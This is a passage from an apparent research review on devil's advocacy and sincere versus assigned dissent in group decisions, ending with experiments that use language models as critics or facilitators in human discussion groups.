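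Listing reasons only loosely resembles Mason's procedure, and some of the best members were probably lucky. Still, no method of discussion matched the best member when answers were checked against the shop's actual sales. This contrasts sharply with Schweiger and Sandberg's experiment, in which judges thought the debating groups' plans were better than anything their best members had written alone.

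### Later research on conflict in teams

No later meta-analysis of the two procedures seems to have replaced Schwenk's from 1990, and Fjermestad opened an integrative assessment of the literature with its results almost thirty years later. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart's dissertation on intelligence techniques, is the closest to an update. Coulthart reviewed a random sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy. The review also found that conflict tends to improve analysis. But these findings probably rest on many of the same experiments as Schwenk's meta-analysis, so they aren't independent confirmation. Coulthart also ran an experiment with 21 students, which supported two of the review's other findings but not the one about conflict.

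Since 2003, researchers have instead pooled studies of conflict that arises naturally in teams, with much less encouraging results. De Dreu and Weingart combined 25 studies and found a correlation of −0.23 between task disagreement and team performance (a d of roughly −0.5). Nine years later, de Wit and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a correlation of −0.01. In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (2025), Yuan, Yin and Sun added the research published since then and again found a negative relationship, which varied substantially across situations, partly with national culture and with how researchers measured conflict.

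Correlations like these can't show that disagreement harms teams, because a failing team has more to disagree about. They also don't test a procedure that confines the conflict to one proposal and one meeting. But they do undermine the simple idea that devil's advocacy works because disagreement about a task is good for groups. De Dreu and Weingart accepted that groups decide better when their members start with different preferences, but warned that the benefit disappears quickly as the conflict intensifies.

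How a team argues also seems to matter, apart from how much it disagrees. DeChurch and colleagues (2013) pooled 45 studies of 3,218 teams and separated the amount of conflict from how members dealt with it. How members dealt with conflict explained 13 per cent of the differences in team performance beyond what the amount of conflict explained. This gives some support to set procedures, since they change how people argue. But the studies measured how teams behaved, and a team told to debate may not acquire the habits of one that argues well.

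Senior managers do not seem to handle disagreement especially well without help. In *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller combined studies of disagreement over strategy among top managers and concluded that it damages relationships and disrupts the exchange of information. The executives at RMK Abrasives, who turned two opposed plans into one, may therefore have been unusual, or Mason's procedure may have given them help that most divided boards lack.

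### How far to trust the pooled results

A few teams produced most of the experiments, and each had its own way of running them.

| Researchers | Usual design | Usual baseline | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosier, Schwenk and co-authors | One person reads written advice | Expert approach | Critique ahead of counter-plan, or no difference |
| Schweiger, Sandberg and co-authors | Groups debate a written case | Consensus | Both conflict procedures ahead |
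| Chanin, Shapiro and Simko | Teams run a simulated firm | Consensus or no set procedure | Dialectical inquiry ahead |
| Mason, Mitroff and Emshoff | Managers plan for their own organisation | None | Participants value dialectical inquiry |

The team, the design and the baseline usually change together in these experiments, though there are exceptions, such as the simulated shop in one of Cosier's. An apparent difference between active and passive studies may therefore only be a difference between Chanin's studies and Cosier's. Statistics can't separate the effect of the design from that of the team when so few teams used more than one design. The teams also tended to get results that supported the methods they favored. This need not involve any dishonesty, because people who believe in a method probably write better instructions for it. Schwenk was also pooling a literature to which Schwenk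 and a regular co-author had contributed heavily.

Publication bias could also have inflated the results. If journals printed only the experiments with 32 people per condition in which the critic did significantly better, the published studies would average a d of about 0.63 if the true d were 0.3, and about 0.58 if it were zero. A reader could hardly tell from the published average whether the method worked.

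The real filter was much weaker than this, since many of the studies report no difference. It probably also affected some comparisons more than others. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry each had supporters who were glad to publish results in its favor, so bias in the comparison between them may partly cancel out. Nobody was promoting the unchallenged expert, so nobody had the same motive to publish an experiment in which the critic made no difference. Schwenk's clearest result is therefore the one most exposed to this bias.

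Other parts of psychology suggest how large the correction might be. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues compared 15 meta-analyses with large, preregistered replications of the same effects. The meta-analytic estimates were almost three times as large on average. If an apparent d of 0.3 shrank by that much, a random result from the better condition would beat a random result from the other about 53 per cent of the time, instead of 58.

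An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3 requires about 175 independent decisions per condition. With groups of four, a comparison of devil's advocacy and consensus would need about 1,400 people. Nobody seems to have attempted a replication on that scale for either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. Tung and Quaddus had 172 people for three procedures.

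## Experiments comparing assigned with sincere dissent

The experiments that Schwenk pooled compared having a critic with having none, so they don't show whether the critic has to believe the criticism. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, published two experiments on this question in 2001, and the devil's advocate did badly in both. Results are more mixed in other researchers' studies of groups whose members could argue with each other.

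### The injury award

In the first experiment, which Nemeth describes in the Spirituality & Health article, groups of four sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges that rose in steps of $75,000 from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000. Nemeth had tested the case beforehand and knew that people would favour a low award. Every participant favoured less than $150,000.

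Each participant saw messages from the other three, but Nemeth's team had written all of them in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others also wanted a low award. In some groups the remaining member, person B, agreed with them. In the other groups B argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

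Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Coders sorted these by which side they favoured and by whether they were the participant's own or paraphrased from somebody else. People who had faced sincere dissent generally had the most thoughts of their own, and they considered both sides fairly evenly. People who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the low award that they already preferred. This is called bolstering, in which a person who hears a challenge thinks of replies to it and ends up with more reasons for the original view.

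Since the script kept the words the same, the difference must come from what people believed about B. In a real meeting, a sincere opponent might also know more than an appointed one or argue harder, and an observer could not tell whether sincerity, knowledge or forcefulness had moved the group.

Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate seems to do the reverse of what people want from one. This goes further than the article's comparison between devil's advocacy and sincere dissent. People who faced the devil's advocate bolstered their own views more than people who faced a sincere dissenter, but they may still have considered both sides more than people who faced no dissent at all. A manager with no sincere opponent available would want to know whether they did.

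Dorothy Leonard, a professor at Harvard Business School, had recommended devil's advocates to executives for years, but she changed her teaching and her books after hearing Nemeth present the experiment at a conference. That is a large change to base on one experiment, in which students wrote down their thoughts about a single case and had no management responsibilities.

### A devil's advocate who believes the criticism

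Perhaps B failed to convince anyone as devil's advocate because the others did not know what B really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group did not know the first advocate's own opinion, knew that the second really agreed with the majority, and knew that the third sincerely held the assigned view.

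Groups of four discussed a management problem on their screens for eight rounds. The dissenter was the experimenters' accomplice and typed the same scripted comments in every condition. The participants then listed as many solutions as they could, and coders counted them and rated their quality.

People who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions and scored higher on a measure of creativity that combined quantity with quality. Results did not differ among the three kinds of devil's advocate on any measure. Nemeth wrote that this surprised almost everyone, because people had expected it to matter whether the advocate believed the argument.

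The believing devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter used the same words and held the same opinion, as the group knew. They differed only in that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to speak, which was enough to remove the advantage of sincere dissent. Doubt about the critic's honesty therefore can't fully explain why assigned dissent is less effective. If the result holds in companies, a board can't solve the problem just by giving the role to the director who already dislikes the plan.

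Nemeth's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for either experiment. This particularly weakens the finding that all three devil's advocates were equally ineffective, because small experiments often miss real differences. An advocate who believes the position may be somewhat more effective than one who is pretending to. The advantage of sincere dissent over all three looks more secure, although each comparison used the same sincere groups. If those groups happened to contain unusually inventive people, they would have done better in all three comparisons.

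Neither experiment measured whether anyone made a correct decision. There is no correct sum for pain and suffering, and a person who thinks of nine solutions may still choose a poor one. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) raise the same problem with this whole line of research when they question whether more creative solutions are necessarily better. Bolstering is harmful only when the view is wrong. When someone hears a bad objection to a good plan, it is useful to think of reasons why the objection is bad.

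Nemeth argues that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is mistaken, and *Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019) repeats this claim in its account of creativity in groups. To test it, researchers need a task in which the group can be right even when the dissenter is wrong.

### What divided groups choose to read

People can also protect an opinion by choosing what to read. This preference for information that supports the option one already favours is called confirmatory information search. For example, a board that has provisionally chosen to build a factory might ask for three reports on rising demand and none on its competitors. It would feel better informed, and would know more about demand, but it would know no more about how the plan could fail.

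*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared the effects of real and assigned disagreement among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, who worked in 67 groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, while in others two favoured one option and the third favoured another. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy to supply the assigned disagreement.

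Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for evidence. Confidence seems to be an important part of the reason. A group whose members disagree is presumably less sure of its choice, so it has more reason to look at evidence that might prove it wrong. A group that agrees may stay just as sure even after asking a member to object.

These participants were working adults who talked to each other in their own words, so the result is more relevant to companies than results from Nemeth's scripted discussions. But the lack of a script also makes the cause less clear. A member who really prefers another option can keep giving reasons for it, while a devil's advocate in a group that agrees has to invent objections to their own preferred choice. The sincere minority may therefore have had better arguments as well as more credibility, and the experiment doesn't show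 how much each contributed.

A less one-sided search does not guarantee a better decision, because members may read an unwelcome report and find a reason to dismiss it.

### Hidden profiles

To test whether disagreement helps groups decide correctly, researchers need a problem with a correct answer. Many use a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the idea in 1985. When every member had all the facts, 83 per cent of their groups chose the best option, compared with only 18 per cent when the facts were divided among members in a way that hid it.

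In the 2006 study, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, some good, such as being able to concentrate for long periods, and some bad, such as a reputation as a know-all.

| | What each member saw | What the group knew in total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |
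| Candidate C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |

All three members saw the same four good points about candidate A, but each saw a different pair of A's six bad points. For C, they all saw the same three bad points and one good point, and each saw a different pair of the other six good points. On any single sheet, A therefore looked better than C. In a pilot test of the materials, 87 per cent of the students who saw all the information chose C, compared with 11 per cent of those who saw only one member's sheet.

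The students memorised their sheets, named the candidate they preferred and handed the sheets back. The researchers then formed groups according to these preferences. They told each group that its members had partly different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. Everyone in a group that found the right candidate entered a draw for music vouchers.

Of the 28 groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 (7 per cent) chose C, the correct candidate. Of the 46 groups whose members preferred different wrong candidates, 12 (26 per cent) chose C. Of the 42 groups in which one member had preferred C from the start, 26 (62 per cent) chose C. All 19 groups whose members had complete information chose C.

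The 26 per cent is the most interesting figure, because members of those groups began with different wrong answers and still did better than groups whose members all began with the same wrong answer, who scored 7 per cent. With this many groups, though, the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference between the two kinds of group could be anywhere from about 3 to 35 percentage points. The benefit of having a member who already prefers the right candidate is better established. It is also larger than one might expect, since that member had only six facts about C, three of them unfavourable, and couldn't prove the case alone.

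In the videotapes, the groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed. They also mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts instead of 54 per cent, and repeated facts about twice as often. In one of the groups that agreed, the members mentioned no facts. They compared preferences, saw that they all preferred the same candidate and chose that one. The benefit of disagreement came mainly from longer and fuller discussion, which brought out more about C even when nobody had proposed C.

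Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and did not find it. In their study, 12 per cent of the divided groups found the best option, compared with 24 per cent of the others. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, this was because Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement by handing out conflicting facts, and at most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of opinions. This explanation is reasonable, and grouping people by their stated preferences avoids the problem. But it also means that assignment to groups was not fully random, and students who liked C based on one sheet may have been unusual in other ways.

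The pilot experiment had no devil's advocate, so it can't show that an assigned critic would have done worse than a sincere dissenter. The table suggests how an assigned critic might fail. Suppose all three members prefer A, and the critic attacks A. The other members recall the bad points they know, and soon the group has heard all six. The group may then turn to B, which still seems to each member to have four good points and two bad. The critic would have to discredit B and D as well before anyone took much interest in C. It would be quicker to ask what each member knows in favour of the candidates that nobody has mentioned, but people don't usually think of that as criticism.

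### The murder mystery

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested an assigned critic on a hidden profile. They used a murder mystery devised by Stasser, in which group members must combine their clues to identify the culprit and clear the other suspects. Some groups discussed it freely, while in others one member had the role of devil's advocate. Roberto (2012) explains in *Devil's Advocates* that this person was told to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently.

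Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions about who the murderer was, even though members presumably knew that their colleague was playing a part. This should not have happened if people simply ignored assigned critics or always responded by bolstering their first opinion.

The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict. Waddell and colleagues therefore recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong habits of critical thinking, and warn that the conflict could make it harder for a team to carry out its decision. They also expect a smaller benefit when the right answer is harder to find.

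When a reader asked what methods the advocates had used, Roberto replied that the researchers had not observed what they did. In other research, he had found critics more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticised existing ideas. An instruction to make people think differently encourages that exploration, so the study may have tested a more effective kind of critic than the term "devil's advocate" suggests.

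In *Information sampling and group decision making* (2006), groups that followed an "advocacy" procedure discussed more facts than groups in free discussion, both facts that everyone knew and facts that only one member knew. In *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, a thesis, groups had to agree on a single solution before negotiating with another group. Assigned devil's advocates made the solutions more accurate and the groups less cohesive, with no significant effect on trust. The thesis suggests using the role in groups that meet once, where a loss of cohesion does less harm.

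### Adding a critic to a divided group

Greitemeyer and colleagues studied how having both kinds of dissent in a group affects escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put even more into it. Each group divided money between two alternatives several times, which gave it the chance to escalate.

Escalation fell in the groups that already disagreed and also had a devil's advocate. The role seems to have strengthened existing disagreement rather than made up for a lack of it. Perhaps it gave members in the minority permission to keep arguing after they would normally have given way. It may also just have made the group spend time on the option most members disliked.

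This need not conflict with Nemeth's second experiment, in which a request to play devil's advocate removed the value of a sincere opinion. The accomplice was the only dissenter in that experiment, so the group had no sincere dissenter left once the accomplice became a devil's advocate. A divided group that appoints a critic may have both a critic and a sincere dissenter. The two results suggest that a manager with one sincere opponent should let that person speak as an opponent and give the role of critic to someone else.

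Less escalation isn't always better, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups were behaving rationally. Suppose the pump firm has spent £25 million on its factory when it discovers the rival. Finishing the factory would cost another £15 million, and it would then be worth only £20 million. The directors should still finish it, because the firm would lose £20 million overall by finishing and £25 million by stopping (assuming it couldn't sell the unfinished factory). A critic who persuaded them to stop would reduce escalation but leave the firm £5 million worse off.

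### Why people discount an assigned critic

Listeners can easily attribute an assigned critic's objection to the role, so they need not ask what the critic knows. The organisational psychologist Adam Grant makes this point, saying that audiences tend not to believe assigned critics, even those who argue with conviction.

Nemeth puts more weight on persuasion. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that one can't argue with a person who is pretending. To win over a sincere opponent, people have to find out what the opponent believes and what might change it, which makes them examine the issue. There is little point in trying to persuade an assigned dissenter, who will keep objecting until the exercise ends, whatever anyone says.

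A dissenter's courage may also matter. A person who contradicts three colleagues risks annoying them, and being willing to do so suggests that the issue is important. A devil's advocate risks much less, because everybody knows they were asked to object.

Assigning a devil's advocate can also make a group feel diligent. The members have heard the other side, as George Ball's colleagues did on Vietnam, and can go ahead with what they already planned to do. The advocate may feel diligent too. Grant describes advocates who state their objections, feel that they have "checked the box" and return to the majority view.

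Nemeth's believing devil's advocate helps distinguish between these explanations. The group knew that this person believed the objections, so it had no reason to attribute them to the role alone. The accomplice could also, in principle, have changed their mind, though the group may have assumed that the role required them to keep objecting. Courage and the feeling of diligence fit the result more easily, but no experiment here separates the two. A researcher could separate them by having one sincere dissenter speak openly and another send the same message anonymously. If courage explains the result, the anonymous message should have less effect.

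These explanations all concern how people hear an objection, but in real meetings assigned critics may also object less well. In *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract published by Business Standard, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie point out that a devil's advocate has little to gain from challenging the dominant view energetically, and so often doesn't. Nemeth's scripts removed this problem by having sincere and assigned critics say the same things, so the gap between them could be wider in a company than in the experiments.

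Nemeth allows one exception, an exercise at an investment firm called Finchwood Capital. After the firm has done its research and decided to buy a share, it requires a memorandum explaining why the decision is wrong. The memorandum takes several days to write and runs to several pages, and the writer has to answer questions about it. Nemeth told Schlitz that this is about as close to sincere dissent as one can get without a dissenter. The case is only an anecdote, with no figures on how the firm's investments did. But the exercise avoids much of the discounting, because it does not depend on an audience believing the critic. The people who made the decision have to work out the opposing case themselves, and they may convince themselves of some of it.

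### When discounting makes sense

Suppose that 30 per cent of the proposals that reach a board have a serious flaw. One director is a sincere critic with good but imperfect judgement, who objects to 70 per cent of the flawed proposals and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 proposals, the director will object to 21 of the 30 flawed ones and 14 of the 70 sound ones. When the board hears an objection, the chance that the proposal is flawed is therefore 21 out of 35. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

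P(flaw | objection) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.6

So the director's objection doubles the chance of a flaw, from 30 to 60 per cent, even before the director gives a reason. If the director doesn't object, the chance falls to 14 per cent, because 9 of the 65 proposals the director lets pass are flawed.

A devil's advocate objects to all 100 proposals, because that is the job. The rates of 0.7 and 0.2 both become 1:

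P(flaw | objection) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

The board learns nothing from the fact that the devil's advocate objected, because objecting is the assigned role. Directors are right to give that fact no weight. They can learn only from the content of the objection, which they would be wrong to ignore.

The content of a devil's advocate's objections can be very informative, but only if the board investigates them. Suppose the directors investigate every objection and find that the devil's advocate raised a serious one for 60 per cent of the flawed proposals and 15 per cent of the sound ones. A serious objection then raises the chance of a flaw to 63 per cent, slightly more than the mere fact of the sincere director's objection did. If the devil's advocate tried hard and found nothing serious, the chance falls to 17 per cent.

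Sincere critics also have to speak up. If the director stays silent half the time, out of politeness or ambition, a proposal the director objects to still has a 60 per cent chance of being flawed, but the board now hears objections to only 10 or 11 of the 30 flawed proposals. The devil's advocate raises a serious objection to 18 of them. An organisation where people are afraid to disagree could therefore do better with an assigned critic, even though each sincere objection carries information that an assigned one lacks.

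This reasoning does not fully excuse the people in Nemeth's second experiment, who knew what the believing devil's advocate thought. Asking for a person's opinion doesn't make it a worse guide to the truth, so they should have given the advocate's opinion about as much weight as the sincere dissenter's. Volunteering an opinion may show that a person holds it strongly, since someone with mild doubts would probably have kept quiet, and this could justify some of the difference in weight.

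The calculation is also about how likely the majority is to be wrong, whereas Nemeth counted ideas. The two are probably connected. Nemeth thinks a persistent, sincere dissenter makes people face the possibility that they are mistaken, and people who take it seriously have more reason to look for other solutions.

### Why management researchers still find a benefit

Schwenk's pooled results favoured a devil's advocate over unchallenged advice, and Schweiger's groups did better with a devil's advocate than with consensus. Nemeth compared assigned dissenters with sincere ones, so those results don't contradict Schwenk's or Schweiger's. An assigned dissenter can be less effective than a sincere one but still better than none.

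They also measured different things.

| Experiment | Varied sincere dissent | Varied assigned dissent | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth's injury award, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Thoughts about the case |
| Nemeth and colleagues, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Number and quality of solutions |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2002 | Yes | Yes | One-sided search for information |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006 | Yes | No | Correct choice |
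| Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Escalation |
| Waddell and colleagues, 2013 | No | Yes | Decision quality on a task with a correct answer |

None of the experiments that compared sincere with assigned dissent checked whether the groups got the right answer. The two experiments with a right answer each varied only one kind of dissent. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* states that natural dissent has proved more effective than contrived dissent at producing high-quality decisions. That may well be true, but these experiments support it only indirectly. Researchers could easily test it directly by giving the pilot task to groups with a sincere dissenter, groups with an assigned one and groups with neither, and counting how many chose candidate C.

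Nemeth's design also leaves out the main benefit of a devil's advocate, which is finding faults that nobody else has noticed. The advocates in the management experiments searched a plan for faults, and some of them found new ones. Nemeth's advocates and sincere dissenters both followed a script, so they couldn't find anything new. This was the right way to isolate the effect of sincerity and measure how much a group loses when its critic is only acting, but it can't measure how much the group gains from assigning someone to look for faults.

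Some of the management experiments may have avoided the problem of critics seeming to play a part. In Valacich and Schwenk's study of carping critics, for example, readers may well have assumed that the consultant meant the criticism. If so, their improved decisions are partly evidence for sincere criticism rather than devil's advocacy.

The full procedure adds a dissenting voice and also sets aside time for criticism before the group settles its final plan. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that this kind of structure, rather than dissent itself, may explain some of the benefits that management researchers reported. If so, a group can get those benefits from a critic whom nobody believes, as long as it has to respond to each objection. The Catholic Church's Promoter of the Faith worked on that principle for centuries.

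Sincere dissent can do harm, as Samba and colleagues found among top managers, and it is hard to arrange. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues advise organisations to form committees from people who already disagree, but admit that this works only when somebody can choose the members and knows their opinions in advance. Because a company can't replace its board for every decision, they call for research on possible substitutes, such as leaders who invite participation and norms that favour criticism.

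Business Standard's extract suggests giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. Grant, following Nemeth, advises leaders to look for someone who already holds a different view, ask that person to present it, and allow time to prepare. In the pump firm, the head of planning could ask the sales director what customers and competitors are doing, and the rumour about the leased site might come out without anyone playing a part. It is less clear what happens once the director agrees to present the case against the factory, because Nemeth's believing devil's advocate also already held the view and spoke when asked. A request for someone's own opinion may sound different to colleagues from a request to play devil's advocate, but none of these experiments compared the two.

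## Experiments with AI devil's advocates in human groups

An AI system can attack a plan without risking a promotion or a friendship, which makes it an obvious candidate for devil's advocate, a role few colleagues want. Since 2024, researchers have tested large language models, which are programs that write text in response to text, as critics in live group discussions, mostly text chats between strangers. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) hoped that such a model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" and avoid the half-heartedness of people who argue against their own beliefs. But a model is still purely an assigned critic if it would argue the other side when someone changed its instructions.

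### The first test

Chiang and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, using GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model. They divided 350 people into 120 groups, nearly all with three members, and asked each group to predict whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years.

Each group also saw predictions from an AI adviser called RiskComp. Chiang and colleagues deliberately made it flawed by removing Black defendants with few earlier offences from the court records they trained it on. RiskComp's predictions were correct for 66 per cent of defendants overall, but for only 48 per cent of Black defendants with few earlier offences. Participants had practised with it on cases that did not reveal this weakness.

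For each defendant, the members made their own predictions, saw RiskComp's prediction, discussed the case and voted. A critic joined the discussion in four of the five conditions.

| | Speaks only at the start | Speaks throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges RiskComp's prediction | 28 groups | 28 groups |
| Challenges the majority's first prediction | 23 groups | 17 groups |

Some critics posted three short objections at the start and nothing afterwards. The interactive critics replied whenever a member argued for the prediction the critic was challenging. The other 24 groups were the control and had no critic.

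Only the interactive critic of RiskComp raised accuracy significantly, by 0.135 standard deviations of accuracy on a given case (p = 0.047). That is a gain of roughly 6 percentage points, or one more correct prediction for every sixteen defendants. The evidence that the critic helped is weak, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.269, and when four critics are compared with one control, the chance that at least one will look significant by luck alone can be as high as 19 per cent.

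None of the critics significantly reduced the groups' reliance on RiskComp's wrong recommendations, which is the main purpose of such a critic. Accuracy improved mostly for the kinds of defendant RiskComp had been trained on, where it was least likely to mislead. The critics received RiskComp's prediction but no information about its training data, so they had no basis for objecting more strongly to predictions that were more likely to be wrong.

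The critics of the majority made no clear difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model could not argue persuasively enough, or that its objections lowered people's confidence. The experiment's design may also explain the result. When the majority agreed with RiskComp, a critic of either one argued for the same side. But when the majority disagreed with RiskComp, the critic of the majority argued for RiskComp's prediction. A group that had correctly spotted a mistake by RiskComp then had to defend its judgement against both RiskComp and the critic. Ordinary devil's advocacy, which opposes whatever the group thinks, may therefore be a poor choice for a group that already has a machine's recommendation.

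### What criticism costs the critic and the group

A human devil's advocate has to contradict people and then keep working with them. Chiang and colleagues cite research suggesting that the role can threaten a person's self-esteem and sense of belonging. If an AI plays the role, no group member has to, but the arguing may still have drawbacks for the group.

In their experiment, people with the interactive critic of RiskComp made the most accurate decisions but rated their own performance lowest, at an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 among people whose critic spoke only at the start. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people in the control groups did (3.8 against 4.4). Although the critic was a machine criticising another machine, people came away thinking less of each other's contributions. They may have been right to, because watching a critic question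 every argument gives people a better idea of how weak the arguments were.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, found that an AI critic made people happier in groups designed to make disagreement risky. They put 48 Koreans into 12 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each senior expected 20,000 won, and the junior expected 15,000 plus another 5,000 if the seniors decided it was deserved, though everyone received 20,000 in the end. The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe option and juniors towards a bold one, so the junior usually faced three people who disagreed and controlled the bonus.

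Each group did one task without AI and the other with a critic based on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. About every eight messages, the critic acknowledged the prevailing view and then gently questioned it. With the critic, juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale, and seniors' rose from 5.7 to 6.2. Both juniors and seniors were also more satisfied with the process. Juniors' psychological safety, meaning their sense that they could disagree without suffering for it, rose from 3.7 to 4.1, but a change that small among 12 people could easily be due to chance. One junior was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion.

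The two critics behaved quite differently, which may explain why only one left people dissatisfied. Chiang's interactive critic could answer every message that sided with RiskComp, and it sometimes repeated itself. Lee's sent messages at intervals, and a separate program checked them for repetition. Some of the dissatisfaction in 2024 may therefore have come from a weak model's tedious arguments.

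Neither experiment included a human critic, so neither can show that an AI critic causes less friction than a person would. The nearest comparison is between human and AI facilitators, who help a group discuss its options without arguing for or against any of them. In an experiment with 1,475 people, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2026) gave some groups of five a human facilitator and others GPT-4o. Both had the same basic instructions, including to make sure that everyone was heard.

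The AI addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages, often to point out that the person had said little. Human facilitators did so in 25 per cent of theirs, and almost a quarter of the facilitators never did. Calling on a silent stranger in front of four others is awkward, and the AI did it in every group. Participants found the AI more distracting than a human facilitator, but they rated their groups no worse. An AI can apparently take over some socially uncomfortable work without much harm to the group. Telling people they are wrong is more uncomfortable than asking them to speak, though, and nobody has compared AI and human critics in the same way.

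### A critic that people can ignore

People who dissent in a group take a social risk, and the courage this shows gives their dissent more influence. An AI critic takes no such risk, so its dissent may have less influence than a person's.

One senior told Lee and colleagues in 2025 that the AI had been a useful trigger at first but became easier to ignore as the discussion went on. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to 96 people in 24 groups. One senior in that experiment said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time. Seniors also noticed that the AI kept changing its position to oppose whatever the group currently favoured, which would make a person lose credibility too.

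People can also ignore an AI because its objections are bad. When the critic in Chiang and colleagues' experiment repeated an argument, one participant suggested that the group "let the devil dance by its own". Others mocked it for asking about facts missing from the defendants' profiles. These participants were judging what the critic said, and would probably have dismissed a human who said the same things. To measure how much the source matters, researchers would need to show groups identical messages labelled as coming from a person or from an AI. Lee and colleagues recommend this comparison but did not make it.

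A study of interaction designers suggests that people take objections seriously even when they know a machine wrote them. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. The students worked alone, so they had no colleagues to impress or offend. Each drafted a proposal and then revised it after one of three exercises. Some only reflected on their work. Some followed written steps for imagining how different people might object. The rest received eight objections, in two rounds, from an AI based on GPT-4.1. Each objection was in the voice of someone the website would affect, and the tone was deliberately harsh.

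| Average per student | Reflection | Written steps | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |

Students with the AI critic edited far more of their ideas than those who only reflected. One had proposed an algorithm to merge similar reports. When the AI objected that residents would feel their effort had been wasted, the student changed the plan to add the later resident's name to the existing report. Another student said it was "so hard not to think about these points", because they had some validity.

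Most of the increase in editing also appeared among students who had only the written steps, and the difference between 1.60 and 1.93 could easily be due to chance. But with 15 students per condition, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation. The AI may have had a clearer advantage in helping people act on criticism. Three students with the written steps made no additions or revisions, and one of them wanted a day or two to work out what the conflicts were. The AI named a specific conflict, which gave students something to fix. Nobody judged whether the final designs were better.

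The designers may have engaged more than Lee's seniors because they had to respond, whereas the seniors could ignore the AI's message. The designers could label each objection useful or not useful, or write their own label, and they called about half useful and a quarter not useful. The Catholic Church likewise required someone to answer the objections of its Promoter of the Faith. Lee and colleagues propose something similar for groups, such as requiring a short reply from each member before a vote.

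Control over the critic had a drawback, however. Before the second round, the students could tell the AI which parts of their design to challenge and which to leave alone. Eleven of the 15 used this to protect ideas they already had, such as the use of a chatbot. Some of these choices may have been sensible, since a designer can't reopen every question. But a board with this option would probably shield its favourite assumption, where criticism was most needed. The directors of the invented pump firm, for example, might ask the AI to concentrate on the cost of each pump and accept that there are no rivals.

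The harsh tone bothered people less than one might expect. One student ignored it and read for information, although another felt the AI had condemned the whole design. Han and Martelaro worry more about the confidence of those who enjoyed the exercise. Several felt surer of their ideas because the AI had "tested" them, though it had only generated comments residents might make, and no resident had seen the designs.

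### Relaying a real member's view

If people discount an AI's arguments because it has no beliefs, one remedy is to have it present a group member's real views. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. A member who is afraid to disagree sends the AI a private message. The AI rewrites the message and posts it to the group as its own opinion at its usual turn, which comes after about eight messages. If no private message is waiting, the AI posts a counterargument of its own.

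The automatic counterarguments are meant to hide which objections come from group members. An ordinary anonymous comment box shows that someone disagrees, and in a small group the others can often guess who. When the AI regularly raises objections too, they can't tell whether a particular objection came from a colleague.

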